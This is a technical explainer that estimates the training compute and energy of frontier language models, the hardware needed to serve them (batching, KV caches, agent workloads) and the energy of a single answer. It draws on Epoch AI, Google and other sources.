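Few developers now publish parameter and token counts for their best models, so outsiders have to estimate training compute. Epoch AI calculates it from those counts when it can, and otherwise multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. When it can't do either, it infers compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, the benchmark method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as five. It doesn't work for reasoning models, which raise their scores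 by using more compute at run time.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ | Published by OpenAI | 1 |
| PaLM 540B | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Published by Google | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Estimate, low precision | 67 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Estimate, low precision | 200 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative estimate | 480 |
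| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Estimate, high precision | 1,500 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Estimate from xAI's statements | 1,600 |

The PaLM figure comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and the estimates from Epoch AI.

Epoch AI also estimated the energy used to train Grok 4. It started with 246 million hours of H100 time at a maximum draw of 700 watts per chip, then multiplied by 2.03 for the other hardware in the building, by a PUE of 1.2, and by 0.75 because chips in training rarely draw their maximum. The result is about 310 GWh, with the total training cost estimated at roughly $490 million.

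Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements were often vague, which leaves room for error in the estimates. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 246 million chip-hours gives 565 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is 57 percent of an H100's peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic, which would be unusually good, or 29 percent of its peak in 8-bit. Either xAI did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, or the estimates of operations and hours are slightly inconsistent.

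*The environmental impact of ICT* repeats another work's estimate that training GPT-4 used 7.2 GWh. That is hard to reconcile with a training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because together the two figures imply 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, nearly twice what Grok 4's run achieved on newer chips. If GPT-4's efficiency was between GPT-3's and Grok 4's, its run used between 13 and 86 GWh.

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 1,600-fold, but energy grew only about 240-fold because the later chips and systems did nearly seven times as much arithmetic per joule. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of roughly 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6. The table's figures for GPT-3 and Grok 4 imply a factor of a little over 4 a year.

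Three trends account for the factor of five. Power for frontier AI grows about 2.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. Hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Runs have also become longer, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the scaling since 2018. A third of a fivefold increase, counted in multiples, is a factor of 1.7:

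2.1 × 1.4 × 1.7 ≈ 5

A longer run uses more energy but doesn't need a larger power connection, so a run's energy can't be calculated from the site's power alone. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) mentions a 140-megawatt xAI datacenter. A site of that size could supply a 310 GWh run in about 92 days at full power. Multiplying its power by a whole year would give 1,226 GWh, about four times the run's energy. A company's total power is even less informative. OpenAI's computing fleet reached about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but the company split its computing that year about evenly between research and serving customers.

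Ostrovsky says that Grok 4's final run used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans does in a year. That comparison counts each person's share of all the energy the country consumes, including fuel for cars and factories. If only household electricity is counted, the run used as much as about 29,000 American homes do in a year, based on Ostrovsky's figure of about 29 kilowatt-hours a day for an average home.

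### The closed models of 2026

There is no public estimate of the compute used to train the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at the trend of 5 times a year gives about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a run in mid-2026, but the compute used for any particular model could differ.

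The figures companies disclose are hard to convert into FLOP. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which covers far more than one training run. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models, which measures how well a model predicts unfamiliar text before post-training (lower is better). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the figures as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then large gains from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Those gains could have come from more compute, better data or more efficient methods. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

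The trend may not have applied to every generation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model and improved it with more post-training. It also forecast that the next flagship would need more compute than GPT-5 or GPT-4.5.

### The work around the final run

These figures cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers also use compute for smaller experiments, abandoned designs, failed runs and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The share was small at all three even though their R&D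 compute budgets differed widely, from about $5 billion at OpenAI that year to $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax.

OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other research for every dollar it spent on final runs. The ratio in FLOP is probably lower, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. The sample is also only three companies, and the estimates for each have wide margins of error.

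Reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, is part of the final run, but the factor of six doesn't apply to it. The model generates many attempts at each problem, called rollouts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to favor the attempts that score well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N FLOP per token for generating an attempt and 6N for learning from it, 8N in all. Some methods also run each attempt through an unchanged reference copy of the model, which adds 2N per token.

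Suppose that a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems, at 10,000 tokens an attempt. It writes 1.6 × 10¹¹ tokens, and the stage takes

8 × 10¹¹ × (1.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP,

about 40 percent of GPT-3's whole training run. In chip-hours the stage costs more than this suggests, because models write token by token and leave much of each chip unused. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pre-training. For reinforcement learning they assume 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. At 25 percent for pre-training and 10 percent for reinforcement learning, a rollout token takes about 3.3 times as much chip time as a token of pre-training.

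Estimates of training compute now have to include post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training, according to Epoch AI, so leaving post-training out made little difference. There is also no agreed way to count synthetic data. If a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could reasonably include some of the larger model's compute.

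### A training run and a human upbringing

At 20 watts, the first 20 years of a person's brain activity take

20 W × 175,000 hours ≈ 3.5 MWh.

GPT-3's training run used about 370 times as much energy as the brain, and Grok 4's used about 88,000 times as much. The whole resting body uses five times as much energy as the brain, so counting it lowers GPT-3's ratio to about 70.

The factor of 370 does not measure how much worse chips compute than brains, because the two may have done different amounts of computation and the results differ. On Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 20 years, twice as many as GPT-3's training took. Across his preferred range, GPT-3's training took anywhere from 50 times a brain's 20-year total to a two-hundredth of it. GPT-3 had read far more than any person, but it could not do most of what a 20-year-old can.

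The comparison also depends on the number of copies, because one training run supplies the parameters for every copy of a model, while each person has to learn separately. If a million copies of Grok 4 ran at once, each one's share of the final run would be 310 kWh, less than a tenth of what one brain uses while growing up. At about 88,000 copies, each share would equal the brain's use. Including the surrounding research at OpenAI's ratio, and assuming that energy follows spending, would raise that number of copies to roughly 900,000. However, the copies would all have the same training and the same gaps, without the variety found in a million people's educations. Developers also replace models every year or two, whereas a person may work for 40 years.

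These training figures don't include the energy needed to run copies of the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) estimated that GPT-3 could write 100 pages using about 0.4 kWh. At that rate, the 1,287 MWh used to train it would be enough to write about 320 million pages. Quoting 1,287 MWh as what GPT-3 "uses" is therefore a mistake, as is assuming that running the model takes no energy once training is over. *AI in 2030* projects that inference over a model's lifetime will take about as much compute as its training.

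### Whether evolution belongs in the account

Some people object that counting only 20 years of brain activity leaves out most of a human's training, since a newborn's brain is already the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a model starts from random numbers.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026). His main concern is data. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. If evolution had done the equivalent of pre-training, he argues, its results would have to be in the genome, which holds about 3 gigabytes, while frontier models take up terabytes. (At two bits for each of its 3 billion letters, the genome holds closer to 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.) He thinks evolution is more like the researcher who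 chooses a network's design and training goals, and that the learning happens within a lifetime. He adds that even trained models need enormous amounts of data to pick up a new skill, and that evolution can't explain this.

This is a good argument against treating evolution as pre-training, but it doesn't settle the energy question. The size of the genome limits how much evolution could pass on, not how much energy the search used. If evolution is instead comparable to researchers' work, its counterpart in AI is the R&D around the final training run, which accounts for most of the compute spending at the companies Denain and Wu examined. Anyone who counts the energy used for that R&D has reason to count the energy used by evolution too, though nobody has a reliable figure for it. The ratios of 370 and 88,000 exclude both.

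Energy already spent, including however much evolution used, matters less for planning than what each additional adult or model copy requires. Another educated adult still takes 20 years and 3.5 MWh of brain energy, while another copy of a trained model needs no further training, only the hardware and electricity to run it.

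## Working out the hardware needed to serve a model

To run a copy of a trained model, chips need enough memory to hold its parameters and enough speed to produce tokens at a useful rate. Hundreds or thousands of users can share one set of parameters, so dividing a company's chips by the number needed to load the model usually gives far too low an estimate of how many copies the company can run. A better estimate accounts for how fast the hardware calculates, how fast it reads its memory and how much the memory holds. Any of these can set the limit, depending on the model, the length of the text and the speed users expect.

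### What happens when a model answers

A prompt's tokens pass through each of the model's layers in turn. For attention, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key determines how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value contains the information passed to them. Neither changes once computed, so the chips store both in the KV cache.

During prefill, the chips have every token of the prompt available, so they can load a block of parameters from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. Prefill time therefore depends mainly on arithmetic. Decode produces one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the active parameters and the conversation's whole KV cache from memory, and they do very little arithmetic with each number they read. This makes decode speed depend mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can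 read their memory.

Four formulas cover most of the calculation:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

memory for weights = total parameters × bytes per parameter

KV cache per token of context = 2 × layers × numbers in each key × bytes per number

speed ceiling for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The cache formula includes a 2 because each token has a key and a value. Like the training formula, the FLOP formula leaves out attention, which matters for long texts.

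### GPT-3 on a server of H100s

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and needs 350 billion FLOP per token. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, its weights take up 350 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a single copy needs at least five H100s, and an operator would normally use a standard server of eight. According to *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), each H100 performs up to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and reads up to 3.3 terabytes (TB) per second, so the server can perform up to 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and read up to 26.4 TB/s.

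For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the two times are

arithmetic: 1,000 × 350 × 10⁹ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 44 milliseconds

reading the weights: 350 GB ÷ 26.4 TB/s ≈ 13 milliseconds.

Chips can read and calculate at the same time, so prefill takes about as long as the slower job, 44 milliseconds. Each token of the answer still requires 13 milliseconds of reading but only 0.04 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time while the model generates the answer. The user gets at most 75 tokens per second.

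More chips raise this ceiling because each one has fewer parameters to read, but the chips also have to combine their partial results. In Erdil's simplest model, they do this four times per layer, or 384 times per token for GPT-3's 96 layers, and each exchange takes longer as the number of chips grows. Erdil calculates a top speed of 148 tokens per second on 42 H100s, beyond which adding chips would slow the model down. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, those 42 chips could generate almost 400 tokens per second.

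Measurements on real hardware show the same gap between prefill and decode. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) ran a model with 540 billion parameters on 64 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Prefill with large batches reached 76 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic rate. Decode with small batches took 29 milliseconds per token. At 8 bits per parameter and about 1.2 TB/s per chip, reading the weights should take 7 milliseconds, so decode ran at roughly a quarter of the speed that memory bandwidth allows.

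### Sharing one set of weights

The arithmetic units are idle for most of decode, so operators batch requests, using the same loaded parameters to process many users' tokens. Reading the weights takes the same time for one user or a hundred, but every user adds their own KV cache. The cache takes up memory, and the chips must also read it for each token.

GPT-3's cache is large. Each key has 12,288 numbers, so one token of context takes

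2 × 96 layers × 12,288 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 MB,

and a full context of 2,048 tokens takes 9.7 GB. After loading the weights, the eight-chip server has 290 GB left, enough for 30 conversations of that length. With one such conversation, it reads 360 GB per token and can produce 73 tokens per second. With 30, it reads all 640 GB, which takes 24 milliseconds, and each user gets 41 tokens per second. Total output rises from 73 to about 1,240 tokens per second on the same hardware.

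Each conversation now uses about a quarter of a chip, although the model is too large to fit on one. Budgeting five H100s for each of 30 copies of GPT-3 would overestimate the hardware needed almost twentyfold.

Batching stops raising total output once arithmetic takes as long as reading. If the caches are small enough to ignore, Erdil shows that this happens at a batch of

bytes per parameter × peak FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth),

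or about 300 users for 16-bit weights on an H100, whatever the size of the model. GPT-3's server could hold 300 conversations of 200 tokens each. At full length, the caches alone would need 2.9 TB, the memory of 37 H100s.

### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of serving Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in April 2026. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips with 13.4 TB of high-bandwidth memory, 576 TB/s of bandwidth and a peak of 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. Each user has to get at least 35 tokens per second, roughly the speed at which Moonshot serves the model.

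At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take 500 GB, which three of the 72 chips could hold. The KV cache takes about 35 KB per token, roughly 1/130 of GPT-3's. Most of the saving comes from multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed list of numbers instead of the full keys and values. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* model card lists 64 attention heads, and storing full keys and values for all of them would take about 1 MB per token, even at one byte per number. The compressed form requires three to four times as much attention arithmetic during decode, but the chips usually have spare arithmetic capacity then.

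Take requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. By the end of its answer, each user's cache holds 9,000 tokens and takes up about 0.3 GB, so

(13.4 TB − 0.5 TB) ÷ 0.315 GB ≈ 41,000 users

would fit in memory. The question is whether the rack can serve that many at 35 tokens per second.

Epoch AI adds up the time each part of the work would take if the whole rack ran at its peak rates. Prefill needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per request. Decode needs 0.5 milliseconds of arithmetic for the 1,000 output tokens (elsewhere Epoch AI puts this at 0.3 milliseconds, which would raise the final throughput by about 15 percent). Reading each user's cache 1,000 times also takes 0.5 milliseconds. Reading the weights 1,000 times takes 868 milliseconds, but the users in a batch share that time.

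Operators can overlap prefill and decode by cutting long prompts into pieces and processing them while the memory is busy with other users' output, a method called chunked prefill. For a batch of B users, the rack then needs whichever of these is longer:

arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory reading: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The two are equal at about 870 users. Smaller batches leave some arithmetic capacity unused. With larger batches, arithmetic limits total output to about 670,000 tokens per second (1,000 every 1.5 milliseconds), so each user's share shrinks as users are added. It would fall to 35 tokens per second at about 19,000 users.

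No rack runs at its peak rates, so Epoch AI fitted its performance model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. In the best fit, chips reached 65 percent of their peak arithmetic rate and 30 percent of their peak bandwidth, and each decoding step had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. This lowers the estimate for the rack to about 400,000 output tokens per second, enough for about 11,400 users at 35 tokens per second each. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the largest test runs used much less than a full rack. The uncorrected model predicted speeds five times too high on average, though it was more accurate at high throughput.

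For longer prompts, Epoch AI gives only combined totals for GB200 racks and the newer GB300 racks. Dividing those totals by the number of racks gives an average somewhat too high for a GB200.

| Input and output tokens | Cache per user | Users that fit in memory | Output tokens per second | Users at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 0.3 GB | 41,000 | 400,000 | 11,400 |
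| 25,000 and 1,000 | 0.9 GB | 14,000 | 125,000 | 3,600 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 4.5 GB | 2,900 | 10,000 | 300 |

In every row, arithmetic limits how many users the rack can serve, and memory could hold several times that many. Making the prompt 16 times longer cuts output about fortyfold because the attention arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the prompt's length. By Epoch AI's formulas, processing one prompt of 128,000 tokens takes the entire rack roughly 70 milliseconds at its peak arithmetic speed, most of it for attention.

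One copy therefore needs less than a hundredth of a chip at short contexts and about a quarter of a chip at the longest. These figures are for Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI guesses is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers of closed models don't publish the parameter counts and attention designs that the calculation needs.

### Speed for each user against total output

The floor of 35 tokens per second is a choice, and a different one would change the number of users. Applying Epoch AI's fitted efficiencies to the 8,000-token case, without any further tricks, gives this rough trade:

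| Users at once | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 124 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 105,000 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 360,000 |

Going from 100 users to 1,000 cuts each user's speed by about 16 percent and multiplies total output by more than eight, while going from 5,000 to 10,000 cuts each user's speed by about 40 percent and adds less than a fifth to the total. An operator who wants cheap tokens will run near the bottom of the table, and one who sells fast responses will stay nearer the middle.

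At the top of the table, the fixed delay limits speed far more than arithmetic or bandwidth does. Generating a token for a single user requires reading only the active parameters, which take up 16 GB at 4 bits. Bandwidth alone would allow 36,000 tokens per second, but the delay of 5 milliseconds per token limits the user to 200. Erdil also concludes that communication delays between chips limit speed more than bandwidth does in large deployments.

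Serving a model at top speed takes far more hardware per token. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3, another mixture-of-experts model, could generate 215 tokens per second for a single user on 14 H100s, or about 15 per chip. A more efficient arrangement serves 247 users on 54 H100s and gives each of them 116 tokens per second, for a total of about 530 per chip. The single user gets tokens less than twice as fast, but each token takes about 35 times as much hardware.

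Larger models are also slower, even with plenty of chips. For models that use all their parameters on every token, Erdil finds that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count. If an 8-billion-parameter model generates 400 tokens per second, this rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter model. Those predictions are close to the fastest speeds that commercial providers offered on Nvidia chips in 2024.

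Because of this trade-off, comparing two systems by their highest throughput can mislead. A system may produce the most tokens per chip only at a speed per user that is too slow for interactive use. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* recommends comparing systems at the same speed per user.

### Experts, shorter numbers and drafted tokens

Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic on every token, but they save little memory reading once a batch is large. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Kimi K2.6 has 384 experts, which are separate blocks of parameters, and sends each token to eight of them, or about 2 percent. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so if the choices were random, a batch of 48 tokens would use 64 percent of the experts and a batch of 100 would use 88 percent. With a large batch, the rack reads nearly all of the model's 1 trillion parameters at every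 step. A mixture-of-experts model therefore needs a larger batch than a dense model with the same number of active parameters to use the hardware well.

Quantization, or storing each parameter in fewer bits, reduces both the memory a model takes up and the amount of data chips must read to run it. Kimi K2.6 would take 2 TB at 16 bits, four times as much as at 4 bits. Recent chips also do arithmetic faster at 4 bits, and NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026) is the model converted to the company's own 4-bit format. Coarser numbers can make a model less accurate, and there is little room to go below 4 bits. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, think further progress may stop at 2 bits.

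Speculative decoding gets several tokens from one reading of the weights. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt. It keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one. The acceptance rule ensures that the output has the same probabilities as if the main model had written every token. If the main model accepts each proposal with probability a, and the draft model proposes k at a time, Erdil's formula for the average number of tokens per pass is

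(1 − aᵏ) ÷ (1 − a).

With four proposed tokens and an 80 percent acceptance rate, speculative decoding produces about three tokens per pass. Erdil estimates that it would speed up Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, from 35 to 71 tokens per second while raising the cost per token by only 12 percent. The method uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so it helps much less when arithmetic is already the limit. Epoch AI estimates that it makes decoding three times as fast but whole requests only 1.6 to 2 times as fast, because prefill gets no faster.

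### Agents mostly reread

Epoch AI's table is for a rack that processes every prompt from scratch. Agents rarely need this. An agent calls the model, runs a tool, adds the result to its context and calls the model again, so each prompt repeats the previous one with a little text added at the end. If the rack still has the KV cache for the repeated part, called the prefix, it only has to prefill the new text.

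*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, which replays 393 coding sessions recorded by the firm's staff. The median request had 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output, and more than 95 percent of the input could come from a cache because it repeated earlier text. The sessions come from one company and mostly from one program, Claude Code, so agents for other work may behave differently.

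Other data support this. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. As of August 2026, the seven-day average of token use was 7.3 trillion for agents and 1.4 trillion for people, and more than 85 percent of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published the 85 percent figure, has a stake in OpenRouter. The article also cites logs from a call-centre consultancy, where 96 percent of the agents' input was old conversation.

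Counting all the tokens processed therefore greatly overstates the arithmetic agents need. For the median request in the SemiAnalysis data, reusing 95 percent of the input cuts the tokens that pass through the model's parameters from about 142,000 to 7,500. Reuse does not reduce the amount of memory read during decode, because each new token still attends to the whole context.

This changes which limit applies to Kimi K2.6. Suppose that 95 percent of a 128,000-token prompt is already in the cache. At Epoch AI's fitted efficiencies, the remaining arithmetic takes about 14 milliseconds of the rack's time per request, and reading the cache for 1,000 output tokens takes about 26 milliseconds. Memory bandwidth is now the limit. At 35 tokens per second, a decoding step can last 29 milliseconds. After the fixed delay of 5 milliseconds, the rack has time to read about 4.1 TB:

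(4.1 TB − 0.5 TB of weights) ÷ 4.5 GB per session ≈ 800 sessions

Even without speculative decoding, they produce about 28,000 tokens per second, nearly three times the 10,000 in the table. Epoch AI calls long-context work "more deeply memory-bound". That is true for agents that keep their caches, but not for the single requests in Epoch's calculation.

Prefill can also delay decode, because the chips may work on a long new prompt while other users wait for their next token. One software change that Quilici and colleagues describe made the scheduler produce some output between pieces of prefill. Output rose 141 percent, and the longest pauses between tokens shrank by 97 percent, but the median wait for a first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

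Operators can avoid much of this conflict by running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and sending the finished cache from the prefill group to the decode group. Nvidia's most competitive results in the benchmark with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, used this arrangement. On AMD's MI355X chips, the arrangement gave only slight gains at high throughput and made fast responses slower. Zhao and Liu expect manufacturers to design different chips for the two phases and point to Nvidia's Rubin CPX, which is for prefill only.

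### When memory capacity is the limit

Estimates of inference hardware traditionally consider arithmetic and bandwidth. Zhao and Liu argue that this omits memory capacity, and that a shortage of it can leave both arithmetic units and bandwidth underused. They define a request's capacity footprint as the memory it needs, including its share of the weights. A coding agent's context can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes passes a million. In their example using Llama 3 70B, a single request from most kinds of agent needs more memory than one B200 chip has. The operator has to add chips to hold the caches, and the arithmetic units on those chips are then mostly idle.

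The example overstates how much memory newer models need for long contexts. Llama 3 70B's KV cache takes about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits, so a context of 300,000 tokens needs close to 100 GB. Kimi K2.6 would need about 10 GB for the same text.

Erdil argued that memory capacity rarely limits an efficient Nvidia system. An H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so a system that produces more than 41 tokens per second for each user can't read everything it stores for each token, and more memory wouldn't help. This assumes that the chips read every stored byte for every token, which isn't true when they serve agents. While an agent waits for a tool or for a person to reply, its cache takes up memory but isn't read. The median pause in the SemiAnalysis data was 3.8 seconds, and about a tenth lasted more than a minute. Speculative decoding, which Erdil sets aside, also weakens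 the argument because it produces several tokens each time the chips read the memory.

Quilici and colleagues measured how memory capacity affects serving DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nvidia's B300 has 50 percent more memory than the B200. The model's weights take the same space on either chip, so most of the extra memory was free for caches. A B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens of context, while a B200 server had room for 22 million. With 384 agent sessions at once, 91 percent of the B300 server's input was already in high-bandwidth memory, compared with only 73 percent for the B200 server with 196 sessions.

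A server can move cache that doesn't fit in GPU memory to its ordinary memory, which is larger but slower. The B200 server reused cache from there for nearly 20 percent of its input. In a test of AMD's software, reloading the cache for 32,000 tokens took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. The software also affects how much of the cache can be reused. An earlier version of AMD's software discarded small pieces of cache that were needed to reuse the rest, so only 5.6 percent of the input could be served from the cache. After a fix, the share rose to 96 percent in the same test.

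Very large models take up much of this space before serving any users. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or 1.4 TB at 4 bits each, and does not fit on one server of eight B200s. The operator has to spread it over more chips, and needs enough users to keep all those chips busy to serve it economically.

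## Measuring the energy of an answer and of an agent's task

The throughput of a server or rack also gives the energy it uses for each token:

joules per token = system power in watts ÷ tokens per second

Quartz, a business news site, puts the power of one rack of Nvidia's AI chips at 120 to 140 kilowatts. If a 140-kilowatt rack produces 50,000 tokens per second, an answer of 500 tokens takes

140,000 W ÷ 50,000 tokens per second = 2.8 J per token

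500 tokens × 2.8 J ÷ 3,600 J per Wh ≈ 0.39 Wh.

At a PUE of 1.2, the site as a whole uses 0.47 Wh for the answer.

The result depends mostly on throughput, which can vary widely on the same hardware. The table below applies the formula to the Kimi K2.6 rack from the previous section, using throughputs from Epoch AI's fitted performance model and assuming a constant power draw of 140 kilowatts. The energy of each answer includes the energy used to process its prompt.

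| Requests on the rack | Output tokens per second | Joules per output token | Energy of a 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000-token prompts, 11,400 users | 400,000 | 0.35 | 0.1 Wh |
| 8,000-token prompts, 100 users | 12,000 | 12 | 3.2 Wh |
| 128,000-token prompts, 300 users | 10,000 | 14 | 3.9 Wh |
| 128,000-token prompts, 95 percent cached, 800 users | 28,000 | 5 | 1.4 Wh |

With a small batch, few users share each reading of the weights, so the same answer takes over 30 times as much energy. A long prompt has a similar effect unless most of it is already in the cache.

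Real servers draw only a little less power when they are less busy. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a server with two Nvidia GPUs running Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. At one chat request per second, the server drew 1,185 watts and produced 401 tokens per second, or 2.96 joules per token. At 16 requests per second, power rose by only 16 percent while throughput nearly quadrupled, so the energy fell to 0.92 joules per token. When the server worked on one mathematics problem at a time, each token took about 30 joules.

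### From 3 watt-hours to 0.24

For two years, the usual figure for a ChatGPT query was 3 Wh. Alex de Vries derived it in a 2023 article in *Joule* from Nvidia's published A100 specifications, GPT-3.5's supposed 175 billion parameters, and assumptions about the length of a typical query. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) call the estimate outdated and object that it leaves out batching.

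In February 2025, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimated that a typical GPT-4o query uses 0.3 Wh, assuming H100s, about 100 billion active parameters and 500 tokens of output. Epoch AI, quoted in Birchtree's *New estimates have ChatGPT using 10x less power than previously thought*, attributed the tenfold drop from an older estimate to improvements in models and chips since early 2023 and to the older estimate assuming too many tokens. It considered even 0.3 Wh somewhat pessimistic. At two FLOP per active parameter per token, the answer needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP. An H100 running at its peak 16-bit rate and rated power would use only 0.02 Wh for this. The estimate is about 15 times higher because it allows for idle arithmetic units and the rest of the server.

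Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He did not say how the figure was calculated, which equipment it included, how long the average query was or which models answered it.

Google's figure followed in August, with much more detail. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, reported that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. They work at Google, and they measured power at the power supplies of the machines that serve Gemini. The 0.24 Wh consists of

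- 0.14 Wh for the accelerators
- 0.06 Wh for the host processors and their memory
- 0.02 Wh for idle machines that Google keeps ready for surges and failures
- 0.02 Wh for cooling and other building overhead.

The total also covers the smaller models that classify prompts and rank answers. It excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the network outside the datacenter.

These later figures agree surprisingly well. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of inference energy and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. Five estimates for an ordinary answer from a large production system were between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. One of these, calculated by Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft, is a median of 0.31 Wh for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Only Google's figure was measured, though, and the others assume different answer lengths or don't state one. The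 agreement suggests that 3 Wh is far too high for a chat answer in 2025, but it doesn't show whether the true average was 0.2 or 0.5 Wh.

Benchmarks that run one request at a time still produce much higher figures. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) criticises the AI Energy Score, a public rating of models, for fixing the batch at one request, which leaves the GPU underused. For Llama 3.1 70B, Oviedo and colleagues list about 1 Wh per query from that rating, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 Wh from two tests under more realistic conditions.

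### What a median leaves out

Google chose the median because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy and would raise the average. The median of 0.24 Wh is therefore reasonable for a typical user but unsuitable for estimating a company's total energy use.

Google's figure for the median prompt is the average energy per prompt of a single model. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this average for each model, ranked the models by it, and reported the average for the model that answered the prompt in the middle of the ranking. If Google moves enough traffic to a smaller model, the median can fall without any model becoming more efficient. This affects how to interpret the 33-fold fall in the median that Google reported over one year, which implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and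 1.4 to better use of the machines, but energy per prompt may have fallen less for someone who kept using the largest model.

All of these figures also describe systems from 2025 or earlier. Applying 0.24 Wh to an agent running on a 2026 model would be as wrong as applying the 2023 figure of 3 Wh to a chat answer in 2025.

### Chip power is not site power

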